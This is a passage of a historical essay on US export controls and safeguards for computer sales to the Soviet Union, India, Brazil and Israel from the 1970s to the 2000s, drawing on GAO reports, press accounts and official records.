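Officials would review sales of larger computers case by case and approve them only for demonstrably peaceful uses. Know-how for designing and making computers remained restricted. China was to face the same rules as the Soviet Union, but in October 1976 the president approved a Control Data sale to China that did not meet the safeguard requirements. The State Department wanted the sale for foreign policy reasons, and the Defense Department judged that, with special conditions, it would not add significantly to China's military strength.

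Other CoCom members disliked the cost of visits, which the companies had to pay. The German delegate calculated that five years of monthly trips to a computer worth 4 million marks would cost about 5 per cent of its value. The British delegate said that ten years of quarterly visits would use up the whole profit. The Americans thought both figures exaggerated and replied that safeguards were a matter of security, not cost.

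### A truck plant and a travel agency

Three Soviet buyers soon wanted computers above the new limit. The Kama River truck plant wanted IBM equipment to run its foundry, the airline Aeroflot wanted two Sperry Univac machines for reservations, and Intourist, the state travel agency, wanted IBM computers for bookings. In October 1974 the Export Administration Review Board, an interdepartmental body that handled difficult licences, asked the Defense Department to convene a task force on safeguards.

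Officials approved the Kama computer first, in mid-1975. GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) explains why. Officials knew that the president wanted American firms in the project and that other countries could supply similar machines. They feared that the computer would be used for weapons research, but thought the Soviets would not risk diverting much capacity from such an important plant. They could not check how large a computer the foundry needed, because the figures came from the Soviets, so they relied on supervision. The task force proposed ten safeguards and wanted company staff on site for four or five years, though according to Daniels the agreement provided for three years.

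IBM would not accept the condition that its employees collect information on computer use for the American government, because the Soviets could charge anyone who carried such information with espionage. The task force therefore had a Kama official submit the monthly reports to the American embassy, with IBM countersigning them. This protected IBM's engineers, but the buyer was now reporting on its own computer use and the seller was vouching for the reports.

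The Intourist system was a harder case. In July 1975 Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, sent the Commerce Secretary the task force's report on it. He had "serious doubts" about approving the sale (Ellsworth, 1975, *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*). The system was the largest American one anyone had proposed for a communist country, with two computers, 48 disk drives and 187 terminals. Intourist expected it to handle up to 11 million travellers in 1978.

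The system's size left a lot of spare capacity. One computer would handle live bookings and needed enough power for the busiest hours, so it would be underused the rest of the time. The other would produce reports and serve as a backup. Intourist could separate the two and swap their roles, so on some days the stronger machine could do the background work, in which outsiders could not easily tell one job from another.

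### What the safeguards did

The task force first looked for a way to make the computers useless for weapons work. Weapons calculations depend heavily on floating-point arithmetic, which lets a computer handle very large and very small numbers. Live bookings did not need it, and IBM estimated that removing it would cost about $50,000. But the instructions for floating-point arithmetic were on a small disk that came with every machine in the series, and an engineer could restore them by reloading the disk and slightly changing the wiring. The Soviets could have borrowed a disk from another installation. The modified machines would also have missed IBM's routine updates unless IBM reworked each one.

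Slowing the arithmetic down instead would have meant rewriting software, at a cost IBM put at about $3 million. The task force also considered storing the instructions in memory that users could not change, and found the engineering too expensive. It concluded that no feasible change to the processors would prevent other uses. (IBM supplied most of the cost estimates and had an interest in selling standard machines, but the reloading problem did not depend on cost.)

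That left conditions on the equipment around the processors and on the people who used them.

The disk drives were small enough to carry to another computer, and the task force considered them two generations ahead of anything the Soviets were known to make. It advised halving the number to 24 until Intourist could show that it needed more. Shipping fewer drives would limit how many could go missing, whereas an inventory could only reveal a loss afterward.

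IBM's Western employees would live near the installation for at least three years, and longer if necessary, until Intourist was using the system for its own work at least 75 per cent of the time. They could enter at any hour and see the documentation for every program. After that, they would visit every month.

Each month the embassy would receive a breakdown of each processor's time by category, such as maintenance, software development, booking work and idle time. It would also show how much of that time IBM staff had been present. IBM's accounting software would generate the figures, and Intourist could not change the operating system without IBM's agreement. If the Americans thought that more than a quarter of the running time was poorly explained, Intourist had to supply details and the Americans could ask IBM to watch more closely.

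After the first year, Intourist could keep no more than four months' supply of spare parts, and IBM would take back the major parts it replaced. If the Americans suspected a serious diversion and got no satisfactory explanation, they could order IBM to withdraw its staff and stop all support. Large computers of the period broke down often, so the machine would then gradually fail. The threat was real, but carrying it out would also have stopped hotel bookings and ended IBM's business with Intourist.

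IBM would train no more than six Soviet system programmers and would teach maintenance engineers only what they needed to look after this equipment. The task force thought most of the useful technology would reach the Soviets through training.

For some of the larger computers, governments demanded records of every calculation, which Daniels calls "core data dumps". The buyer had to hand these to the American embassy for intelligence analysts to examine. The Intourist task force noted that more thorough monitoring was possible, but that the government would have to pay to process the data.

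The group judged that its safeguards "can be reasonably effective in deterring and detecting" significant diversions of computer time to military work. The body of the report is more cautious, and says a substantial diversion on the background computer would have "some chance" of being detected. A small chance of discovery might still deter Soviet officials who expected to lose IBM's support, but it gives a government deciding whether to sell only weak assurance that no diversion has happened.

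The task force had no safeguard against one kind of misuse. Intourist worked closely with the KGB, the Soviet security service, which had received a machine-produced daily list of arriving tourists since 1961. A fast database of every traveller's itinerary would make surveillance much easier. KGB officers could read the same records through ordinary terminals while Intourist took bookings, and the usage report would show normal booking work. Monitoring a computer's use cannot distinguish a harmful purpose from a permitted one when both need the same computation.

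The task force also warned that safeguards reduce the chance of diversion at each installation without removing it, so the overall risk grows with every sale. If each supervised computer independently had a 5 per cent chance of a serious, undetected diversion, the chance of at least one among ten computers would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The task force therefore advised keeping such installations few and small.

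In September 1975 the review board refused the Intourist licence, saying that nobody could adequately safeguard such a large system. IBM and Intourist then agreed on one smaller computer, the 370/145, which was below the 32-million limit. The United States licensed it in September 1976, requiring resident staff and monthly reports. Supervision made the sale possible only after the buyer had accepted a much weaker machine. American officials later adapted several of these conditions for a Cray supercomputer exported to India.

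### The Cyber 76

The largest request came from the Hydrometeorological Centre in Moscow, one of three world centres in the United Nations' weather-data network. The centre had a single BESM-6, with one-sixteenth of the computing power of the regional centre in Montreal. In August 1975 Control Data applied to sell it a Cyber 76, at a price Time reported as $13 million. American weather officials supported a more powerful computer for Moscow because Soviet forecasts were consistently poorer than their own, and better ones would help everybody. But the American military used the Cyber 76 for nuclear weapons design, missile tracking and codebreaking, and officials feared the Soviets would do the same.

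Control Data offered more supervision than any earlier supplier. Two of its employees would live in Moscow, and they alone would hold the source code of an operating system written specially for this machine. Running any other software would halt the computer and leave a record. The company would also monitor the machine over a communications line from the United States.

The National Bureau of Standards assembled 26 experts from several departments to judge the offer. In June 1976 they reported that no workable or affordable safeguards existed for this computer, and unanimously recommended refusal. They mainly feared that the Soviets could run military calculations in bursts of 100 milliseconds, which would be too short to detect but strategically significant in total.

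Control Data called the argument "specious". The Soviets would have to run 12,000 bursts that short every day to accumulate ten hours a month, and the company said its records would easily show this. It put one body of American nuclear work at 450 hours on a Cyber 76, which would take almost four years at ten hours a month. The company pointed out that a BESM-6 could already handle small calculations.

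The arithmetic is correct, but the company assumed that each burst would appear as a separate job. A programmer who hid the extra work inside the forecasting program would leave a record of one long weather calculation. To catch that, the two residents would have had to understand the forecasting program well enough to notice what did not belong in it.

Daniels sees the change in threshold from a quarter of capacity to 100 milliseconds as a sign that détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, was fading. Politics surely played a part, but the size of the machine also explains a good deal of the change. The table shows a quarter of each system's computing capacity, measured in BESM-6s.

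| System | Processing data rate | A quarter of it, in BESM-6s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kama truck plant, one IBM 370/158 | 44 | 0.8 |
| Intourist's larger proposal, two IBM 370/158s | 88 | 1.7 |
| Weather centre, Cyber 76 | 723.5 | 14 |

The same diversion would have given the Soviets the equivalent of less than one extra BESM-6 at Kama but about fourteen at the weather centre. Even the ten hours a month in Control Data's example would have equalled about 560 hours on a BESM-6, or more than three weeks of continuous running. Processing data rate is a crude measure, but no plausible correction would close a gap that wide. Refusing the Cyber 76 was therefore consistent with approving the Kama computer, and officials could have defended the refusal without the claim about milliseconds.

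Control Data kept pressing for the sale for a year. Time reported that President Carter had at first favoured it. According to Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative columnist who opposed the sale, 309 members of Congress joined an appeal to Carter to stop it. The Commerce Department refused the licence on 23 June 1977.

Smaller members of the bloc met the same resistance. Romania set up a joint venture with Control Data to make disk drives and printers, mainly because it hoped to buy a powerful computer for oil exploration later and depend less on Moscow, according to Phenomenal World (2021). Neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department would support the computer sale.

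### The critics, and GAO's review

The Bucy task force's worry about know-how also came up in the debate over the Cyber 76. Control Data told its critics that a computer was an application of technology and not the technology itself. That was a weak reply because the machine came with instruction, manuals and years of contact with the maker's engineers. Time quoted an expert on Soviet computing, Bohdan Szuprowicz, who suspected that Moscow was buying single examples of the best Western models as patterns for its own. Supervisors could do little about that, since the buyer could learn from a machine while using it exactly as promised. In a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, Costick (1977) also discussed the Cyber 76 and described computers as critical to weapons and intelligence work.

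Opinions also differed on what the controls had to achieve. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) describes a middle position between promoting and reducing trade, which holds that controls work well enough if they make a technology slow or expensive to obtain. By that standard, supervision succeeds if diverting computer time is harder than getting a computer some other way. Export violations were another way to get one, and 18 of the 51 violation cases that the Commerce Department reviewed in the mid-1970s involved computers or related equipment. The investigators found 58 instances of violations abroad, including 17 in West Germany and 8 in Switzerland. Most diversions happened in Western Europe after an ordinary licensed export, with no resident engineer present.

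In 1983 GAO reviewed eight disputed licences for exports to the Soviet bloc at a senator's request. It found that officials had recognised and debated the military risk in seven of them, and had often reduced it before approving the sale. In the eighth, they missed that processors inside oil-exploration equipment could also help hunt submarines. GAO worked mainly from government files up to ten years old, so it could judge how officials had made decisions but not what the Soviets had done with the goods.

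Computers were comparatively easy to supervise, as two of the other cases show. In 1978 the government licensed technical data on heat-resistant metal coatings, on condition that the company gave no more than the most basic demonstrations. GAO called this compromise "unenforceable and poorly conceived". The licences did not name a final user, and by the time officials revoked them in January 1980, the company had handed over all the data. In Poland, an American team could not see much of the chipmaking equipment supplied by a foreign firm. A senior official explained that Poland had acquired some of its equipment illegally and might lose suppliers if the Americans confirmed it. Polish officials said they could get any equipment they really wanted, although buying second-hand might cost twice as much.

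The Commerce Department could not find the Kama licence, so GAO could not establish whether all the agreed safeguards had become conditions of the sale. Other documents suggested that the licence might have left out the limits on training and technical information, which the task force had considered essential. IBM had no obligation to observe conditions that were not in its licence.

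## Supercomputers for India, Israel and Brazil

American officials supervised computers in Moscow because the buyers belonged to the opposing bloc. India was a democracy and a leading nonaligned state, but it bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union, had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, and had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Officials in Washington feared that Soviet engineers would get to study any advanced machine sold to India, or that Indian scientists would design warheads and missiles on it. They had similar fears about weapons design in Israel and Brazil, which had also stayed out of the treaty.

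### The memorandum of 1984

India and the United States tried to settle these worries in general before they argued about a particular machine. *Import of advanced technology from USA*, a minister's late-1985 answer to the upper house of India's parliament, dates the resulting memorandum of understanding on technology transfer to November 1984 and its procedures to May 1985. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, puts the signing in December. According to its account, India assured the United States that it would not use American technology for nuclear proliferation or missile production, and the United States loosened its controls.

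The memorandum used a version of the import certificate. *Section 6(4) in The Foreign Trade (Regulation) Rules, 1993* (Indian Kanoon, 1993) requires anyone importing American goods under the memorandum to comply with all the conditions and assurances in the certificate. An importer who breached the certificate by passing the goods to a missile laboratory would therefore break Indian law as well as the terms of an American licence.

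Assurances of this kind were tedious for small purchases. V. Siddhartha, an Indian critic of export controls, told an industry summit in New Delhi in 1995 what Indian machine tool makers had to sign in about 1992. To import parts as ordinary as limit switches and ball screws, they certified that neither the armed forces nor the police would use them, and that they would not go into weapons, missiles or nuclear equipment. (Siddhartha (1996), in *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, was describing foreign controls in general, and the American ones were only part of them.)

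GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) found that the United States did not systematically verify such promises about nuclear use, because it treated them as official commitments negotiated by diplomats. A State Department official said that the only way to check was to visit after shipment, and nobody used visits for that purpose. The United States therefore probably relied on India's word for most goods.

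By the end of 1985 the United States had licensed a data system for an Indian frigate and agreed to export the General Electric F-404 engine for the Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter India was designing. Both were military goods, so India's assurances against nuclear and missile use had not limited the trade to civilian goods.

### A computer for the monsoon

A harder test came when India sought an American supercomputer, preferably a two-processor Cray X-MP, to forecast the monsoon rains on which most of its farming depended. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, published in December 1986, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. A forecast that took 150 hours would be ready only after six of the ten days had passed.

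India had almost no chance of buying a supercomputer without conditions. The United States and Japan were the only makers, and in 1984 they had negotiated a plan to control exports to other countries. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) describes the American side of the plan as informal guidelines worked out between manufacturers and a group led by the Commerce Department. American firms complained that Japan applied its own guidelines more loosely. India showed interest in a Japanese machine, but in November 1986 Washington and Tokyo agreed on ground rules for competing for the order.

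The United States and India spent about a year negotiating safeguards. The Americans had wanted their own people to operate the computer and to make surprise inspections, and India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. In December 1986 the negotiators reached a tentative agreement, and The Christian Science Monitor reported a general belief that the Americans had dropped both demands. Sources close to the talks told Reuters that each side had conceded more than its instructions allowed. The State Department wanted better relations with India, while much of the opposition came from the Defense Department.

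In March 1987 the United States offered India a weaker computer than the one it had asked for. An Indian official told Reuters that if this was true, the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns". The American embassy called the machine "powerful" and relevant to India's needs, and said that the United States accepted "our mutual agreement as the basis for the sale". The embassy's statement is very direct evidence that the safeguards were a condition of the licence.

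India accepted the offer in October, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports two agreements, one covering a $20 million sale and the other setting guidelines for later computer exports to India. The machine was a Cray XMP-14, which had one processor where the XMP-24 had two. Cray had sold that model only to America's Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company.

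The Indian government defended the purchase in parliament the next month. In the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), K. Natwar Singh, a foreign affairs minister, says that the Americans did not consider the XMP-24 "releasable", but that the smaller machine met India's needs and contained the same technology, with identical processors. If he was right, withholding the XMP-24 did not protect the processor design, because Soviet engineers could have learned as much from the XMP-14. Selling the smaller model did limit how much computing anyone could divert to weapons work. Officials had limited Soviet buyers' computing power in the same way when they licensed Intourist one modest machine after refusing it two large ones.

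In a letter to President Reagan (National Security Archive, 1987), Gandhi wrote that the supercomputer and the Light Combat Aircraft had acquired "a special symbolic status". He expected the computer to be a "precursor of greater cooperation" and hoped it would be upgraded quickly. The two governments had agreed to consult regularly so that future exports would keep pace with the technology.

Verification therefore let India buy something it could not otherwise have bought, but the safeguards were not the only reason for the sale. Reagan had promised in 1985 to allow high-technology sales, and the approaching visit gave both governments a deadline. A less friendly administration could have refused the sale even with the same safeguards.

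### Who could use it

The Cray went to the weather forecasting centre in New Delhi in 1988. The Americans kept a presence there, whatever they had conceded about operators and surprise inspections. Siddhartha describes American officials watching whether the centre observed the conditions, which included a ban on nuclear use. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, that the machine was under direct American security until 1994. With officials already on site, the United States had less need for surprise inspections.

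In May 1992 the Times of India reported that scientists had tried to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" for the Light Combat Aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but were turned away. In the Washington Post article *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, Auerbach (1993) reports that Indian newspapers complained of "American highhandedness", while Cray officials cited the same articles as proof that the safeguards worked.

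Both were right about what had happened. India had paid for a computer that its own engineers could not use for a national project. The United States had agreed to supply the aircraft's engine but was keeping the aircraft's designers off the computer. The refusal was a term of the sale, and the engineers reportedly wanted to do missile work as well, so the two decisions were less inconsistent than they look.

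The incident also shows why a weather centre was fairly easy to protect. It had one task, so a guard could see that an aircraft engineer asking for computer time was out of place without understanding the calculations. The Times of India story is good evidence that the rules about users worked at least once, but not much evidence about misuse by people who were allowed in.

### The Cray that stayed in Wisconsin

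The next Indian customer was the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, a research university that ordered a Cray for about $10 million. The company built the machine around 1990. American opponents of the sale pointed out that the institute studied supersonic combustion and stresses on rocket bodies. Its researchers had many legitimate reasons to run calculations that resembled missile work, so an inspector could not rely on the kind of rule used at the weather centre.

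In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush approved several of the disputed computer licences for Brazil, India and China and required "stringent safeguards" to ensure peaceful civilian use, according to a White House statement. The statement did not name the buyers, but the institute was probably one of them, because the argument over how to safeguard its Cray continued for two years, until India withdrew in December 1992.

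(Ahmed and Mazumdar, writing in 1998, put the collapse in 1991 and blamed an American speed limit of 900 MTOPS. Auerbach's account dates from three months after the withdrawal and quotes Cray, so it is probably more reliable. The 900 figure also does not match the known rules. In June 1991, Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, announced that the United States and Japan would define a supercomputer as anything above 195, and would require strict safeguards for buyers outside the NPT.)

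Cray could not find another customer because most institutions wanted something newer. In March 1993 the machine was in Cray's factory with its outer panels removed, and engineers were using it to test replacement parts.

Opinion in Washington was divided. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair "a horror story" that had hurt both trade and non-proliferation. Gary Milhollin, a law professor who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control and campaigned against such sales, thought that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. He said that "just because somebody can make a pistol" did not mean that the United States should sell him an assault rifle.

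For a buyer, two years of negotiation over safeguards are hard to distinguish from a refusal. The institute would have been better off if Washington had refused in 1990, because it could have spent the time and money on something else.

### India's own machines

India responded by building supercomputers. Its government gave about $10 million, the price of the Cray, to a programme that produced a machine called PARAM within three years. PARAM linked as many as 256 small, widely available computers and divided each problem among them, a method called massively parallel processing, whereas a conventional Cray relied on one or a few very fast processors. Export controls on supercomputers could not easily stop India from building such a machine, because the computers it linked were not supercomputers.

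According to Auerbach, the latest PARAM in early 1993 was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, though still far weaker than Cray's best. It cost about $350,000, and its 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. Indian scientists could use it in the nuclear programme without asking anyone's permission. Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray in Washington, said that the American government had "essentially created competition" for its own computer makers. She did not think Cray's better product could overcome India's anger at having to give up control over how it used the machine.

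The dates do not support the strongest version of that claim. According to Siddhartha's chronology, the National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore confirmed in 1986 that a parallel computer was feasible, two years before the first Cray arrived, and the larger efforts, including PARAM, began in 1989 or later. Down To Earth's *Computers decontrolled* (1993) puts an American ban on supercomputer exports to India in 1989 as well. So the failed sale of 1992 cannot have started the programme, although the earlier obstruction may well have. Having a domestic alternative must have made it easier for India to walk away from the sale.

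The terms for India's weather-forecasting Cray excluded space and nuclear work, so the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which was central to the nuclear programme, and a defence research group had to build their own computers. The Americans would not have accepted any of the safeguards on offer for a supercomputer at either site.

PARAM was also less of a substitute than its speed suggests. The figure of 28 times is presumably theoretical, the combined speed of all its processors. A program written for a Cray had to be divided up again before it ran well on a parallel machine. Around 1994, engineers adapted some of the weather centre's forecasting programs to three Indian computers. Lokesh Bhasin, who worked on the PARAM version and later joined the American firm selling Crays, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. V. P. Bhatkar, who headed the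 centre that made PARAM and so also had a product to defend, replied that his machine met the benchmarks even though the programs had been designed for a Cray.

The later choices of Indian customers are better evidence. By 1996 Bhatkar's centre had sold 30 machines, four of them abroad, but the weather centre was reportedly planning to buy another Cray. The Bhabha centre was reportedly planning to buy one too, for high-speed work that it said would require modifying its own computers. C. K. Raju, a former PARAM scientist, warned that Indian laboratories would neglect their own designs once they had a Cray, and that the Americans might then refuse them the next one. According to Ahmed and Mazumdar, the weather service still wanted a new Cray to replace its old one in 1998, at a cost of about 500 million rupees.

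Siddhartha concluded from the episode that Western governments had turned controls designed for the Soviet bloc against the South because they feared its economic and military rise. He also noted that the membership of the control groups was almost wholly white. His slides pair each Indian advance with a change in foreign policy. They show Indian machines matching mid-range American workstations by late 1994 and the United States relaxing its computer controls markedly in October 1995.

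Johnston offers another explanation for the relaxation. Ordinary workstations were reaching speeds that the US government classed as supercomputing, and American manufacturers lobbied hard for higher limits. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised the threshold about tenfold, to 2,000 MTOPS, and the change applied far beyond India. Indian competition may have added a little to the pressure, but the relaxation would almost certainly have happened without it. India, meanwhile, became a supplier itself, and in April 1995 it began requiring licences for exports of parallel supercomputers.

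### Brazil's aircraft maker

The dispute over Brazil concerned much smaller equipment. IBM wanted to sell Embraer, an aircraft company linked to the Brazilian air force, two vector processors for $400,000. These add-on units would raise Embraer's existing IBM mainframe to supercomputer speed. The University of São Paulo also wanted an IBM machine.

Milhollin argued against both sales in The Washington Post (1990). Embraer part-owned a firm that was trying to turn a Brazilian space rocket into a missile, and Libya had offered to pay for long-range missiles. He did not think inspectors could help, because Embraer was entitled to calculate how air flows around the nose and wings of an aircraft, and the calculations for a missile are basically the same. Even with complete records of the computer's work, an inspector would still have to guess what the results were for.

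The same strong objection applied to Intourist's booking records, and it holds even if Brazil is honest. Milhollin weakened his case elsewhere, though, by writing that the Reagan administration had kept supercomputers away from countries trying to get the bomb, although it had approved the Cray for India's weather forecasting in 1987.

He also made the good point that several inspections a year would soon cost more than IBM's profit on a $400,000 sale. If supervision cost $50,000 a year for five years, the total would be more than 60 per cent of the price of Embraer's equipment, but little more than 1 per cent of the price of India's weather Cray. Each installation needs roughly the same number of visits whatever the hardware's price, so close supervision becomes harder to justify as computing gets cheaper.

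*Must the U.S. Give Brazil and Iraq the Bomb?*, a Wisconsin Project reprint of an article by an opponent of the sales, reports that the Commerce and State Departments backed IBM's sale to Brazil, while the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed it. Accounts of the Defense Department's view conflict. Milhollin wrote in April 1990 that it had come to favour the exports, but Tech Monitor listed it among the opponents when Senator Robert Kasten tried to block the sale. Kasten feared that Saddam Hussein would use the computer, because Brazil traded food for Iraqi oil and had reportedly sold Iraq rocket parts. In December 1990, Bush approved exports to Brazil, with safeguards.

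Brazilian officials did not feel they had won reliable access. In July 1992 the ambassador in Washington, Rubens Ricúpero, learned that the United States had put Brazil on a list of countries whose purchases needed individual licences. In *Cable from Ambassador Ricúpero to Brazilian Foreign Ministry*, Ricúpero (1992) advised President Collor to write to Bush expressing Brazil's disappointment. After Brazil and Argentina committed themselves to international inspection of their nuclear materials, the Commerce Department took both off its list of countries of nuclear concern in October 1993. This broad commitment on nuclear policy probably did more for Brazilian buyers than promises about individual computers.

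### Israel's open network

Technion, Israel's leading technical university, began raising money for a Cray in 1988. Its supporters wrote that a project taking one month on the machine would take more than eight years on Technion's existing equipment. According to JTA's *U.S. Administration Contemplating Not Selling Supercomputer to Israel*, Technion scientists were already travelling to the United States and West Germany to run large calculations on supercomputers there. A ban on exporting the hardware therefore slowed their work but did not end their access to supercomputers.

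The United States refused Cray the licence in 1989 because Technion did research on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. In November 1994 it approved a larger sale of nine machines, which the Wisconsin Project lists in *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. The two most powerful were an IBM of 6,796 MTOPS and a Cray of 5,225 MTOPS for a computing centre that served a network of Israeli universities. The other seven were rated between 1,071 and 1,421 MTOPS, and one went to Technion.

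The main dispute was over the network. One official who opposed the sale said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access" and called the conditions a "fig leaf". Scientists at several universities could log on, and some of those universities had supplied physicists to Israel's nuclear laboratories. Israel also had permission to design aircraft on the machine, so even if an expert suspected that an airflow calculation was for a missile, the evidence would be too weak to support a diplomatic protest.

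Cray's security plan gave its staff access to the computer at all times, but they would not watch it constantly and could not disable it. Technical committees were to oversee whether Israel kept its promises. A company spokesman said that if a large calculation looked suspicious, the American government would know about it and could ask Israel for a copy.

Cray also thought that open access was a safeguard, because a weapons designer would not want to expose secret data and software on a shared network. The Energy Department, which had first voted against the large Cray, came to a similar view. It changed its vote to yes but opposed the seven smaller machines, because its officials reasoned that scientists who wanted to work on bombs would run less risk of detection on a computer inside their own university than on a shared one.

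Openness probably did discourage secret government projects that needed large amounts of classified data. It was less helpful against a physicist who developed general methods on the network and later took them to a weapons laboratory. The Energy Department's concern about the small machines was also reasonable, because the seven together had about 9,100 MTOPS, three-quarters as much as the two big ones. Scientists could not easily combine them on one problem, however. The National Security Council ended the argument over the Cray by approving it, and the smaller machines got licences despite the objection.

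The requests did not stop there. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, Israel later asked to double the Cray's speed to 10,425 MTOPS and to move the computing centre. The defence ministry also asked to upgrade a Digital Equipment computer already in Israel and use it at a secret military site. A re-export condition gives the seller's government a say in such changes. Refusing an upgrade to a friendly customer is awkward, however, and every approval makes the next refusal harder. (The Wisconsin Project opposed these sales and chose its examples accordingly, but its account of the agencies' votes is detailed and at times unflattering to its own side.)

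### How the three countries fared

Supercomputers were a tiny part of the trade. GAO counted all applications from fiscal 1988 to 1992 for dual-use goods with nuclear uses, most of which were ordinary computers. It also counted inspections in fiscal 1991 and 1992.

| | India | Israel | Brazil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 3,978 | 6,603 | 7,476 |
| Approved | 76.7% | 89.8% | 93.2% |
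| Refused | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Returned, cancelled, suspended or pending | 21.6% | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| Approved for buyers with suspected links to nuclear weapons work | 64% of 317 | 82% of 1,075 | 80% of 401 |
| Pre-licence checks, fiscal 1991–92 | 24 | 23 | 31 |
| Post-shipment verifications, fiscal 1991–92 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Refusals were rare everywhere. India's disadvantage lay almost entirely in applications that were returned without a decision or were still pending. Officials returned an application when the exporter withdrew it or gave too little information, or when the goods needed no licence, so not every return was a lost sale. Still, an Indian buyer was more than three times as likely as a Brazilian one to be left without a decision.

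India also received about twice as many checks relative to its applications, roughly 8 per thousand applications against 4 or 5 for the others. This comparison is rough because it uses two years of checks and five years of applications. More checking did not bring India a higher approval rate, probably because the same suspicion of Indian buyers led officials to inspect more and approve less.

The inspections revealed little in any case. Embassy staff usually lacked the technical knowledge to see how someone might divert the goods, and often sent local employees to inspect their own country's facilities. About 39 per cent of the pre-licence checks in eight countries of concern were of buyers whom the Energy Department had already identified as a nuclear worry, and visiting a well-known nuclear laboratory was unlikely to show anything new about it.

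Israel got the most favourable treatment for sensitive computers. From 1988 to 1992 the United States issued 238 computer licences to Israeli buyers linked to the country's uninspected nuclear programme. The machines were generally more powerful than any the United States sold to comparable buyers elsewhere. For 62 of the licences, Israel's government gave assurances against nuclear use, which the United States did not verify. A State Department official attributed the approvals to the overall relationship between the two countries and to the policy of keeping Israel militarily stronger than its neighbours. The availability of similar computers from other countries also influenced some approvals.

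Political trust did more than verification to secure licences in these cases. India accepted officials at its weather centre in return for one modest supercomputer, while Israel obtained hundreds of licences with a promise in about a quarter of the cases. The United States did refuse Israel some licences, including 19 for high-powered computers to a military buyer. Accepting inspection could still improve a nonaligned state's position without making up for the lack of an alliance.

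GAO's licensing data begin in fiscal 1985, after the 1984 memorandum, and Commerce officials considered the entries before 1988 less reliable, so the data cannot show whether the memorandum increased Indian purchases. It seems most likely that the memorandum gave India a procedure for buying goods that Washington was already inclined to sell, and that the supercomputer sale depended on the safeguards.

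### The arrangement of 2004

The United States tightened its policy again after India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, months after Congress had required visits to the faster American computers in India. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for India Should Continue to Be Closely Monitored* (2007) recounts that the United States then refused almost all licences for goods controlled for nuclear or missile reasons. President George W. Bush waived the sanctions in September 2001, and officials went back to deciding licences case by case.

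American officials were already approving most licence applications for India before the two governments made any new arrangement for inspections. In fiscal 2003 they approved 619 applications worth $57 million, refused 72 worth $15 million and returned 229 worth $36 million. About two-thirds of the returned applications needed no individual licence. Excluding returned applications, the approval rate for all goods was about 90 per cent. Roughly a third of the year's applications were for ordinary goods outside the control list, such as those going to buyers on the Entity List, and officials approved about 83 per cent of these.

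In January 2004 the two governments announced the Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, a series of reciprocal moves on nuclear safety, space and high-technology trade. The United States removed licence requirements as it judged that India had completed each step. That September the Commerce Department and India's foreign ministry agreed on an End-Use Visit Arrangement, and from November an American export control officer worked in New Delhi.

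In *Monitor of High Tech Products* (2005), a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, a minister said that India would facilitate checks on selected dual-use goods before licensing and after shipment. As a result, the minister said, American licensing had become more liberal and predictable, and high-technology trade had grown. The minister added that the focus was "on end-use and not on end-users". The distinction mattered in Delhi because a check on an Indian institution could look like a foreign judgement on its character. But in February 2003 India had agreed to cooperate in verifying both end users and end uses, and a pre-licence check is mainly a check on the buyer.

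American auditors at the Office of Inspector General concluded that the same arrangement "limits the effectiveness and utility" of checks in India. Visits to private companies generally took place on time, but visits to government bodies sometimes did not. In two cases a government body failed to cooperate and the check was abandoned, although under the Commerce Department's own criteria it should have received an unfavourable rating. The auditors kept most of the reasons for their conclusion secret.

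American goods exports to India did grow, reaching almost $8 billion in 2005, nearly double the 2002 figure. Only about 1 per cent of them needed a licence, however, so most of the growth had nothing to do with verification. The effect on controlled goods is clearer from the number of licence applications for India, which rose from 784 in fiscal 2002 to 1,226 in 2004 and fell to 827 in 2006. The fall came mainly because the Commerce Department removed licensing requirements. It estimated that it had eliminated about a quarter of those for India by dropping most controls that only the United States imposed and by taking some Indian organisations off the Entity List.

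The arrangement was part of the bargain that produced these changes, so India had some reason to claim a benefit. But the United States kept relaxing its rules while its own auditors thought the inspections were getting weaker. By then, American officials saw India as a partner against terrorism and a counterbalance to China, and that shift probably contributed more to the new access than the checks did.

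The Americans were also slow to use the rights they had. Some licences for exports to India required the exporter to report each shipment within 30 days, so that American officials could plan a visit. The auditors looked at 24 of these licences and found that exporters had reported late on 11, one by more than three years. The Commerce Department had recommended further licences for some exporters who had not complied.

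## Easier licensing for China and Eastern Europe

China's access to Western technology improved steadily through the 1980s, although it was on CoCom's list of proscribed countries and allowed no inspections after delivery until 1998. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia also got easier terms from 1990, but CoCom required them to adopt safeguards first. India was never on the list, yet it had to accept American officials on the site to buy one weather computer.

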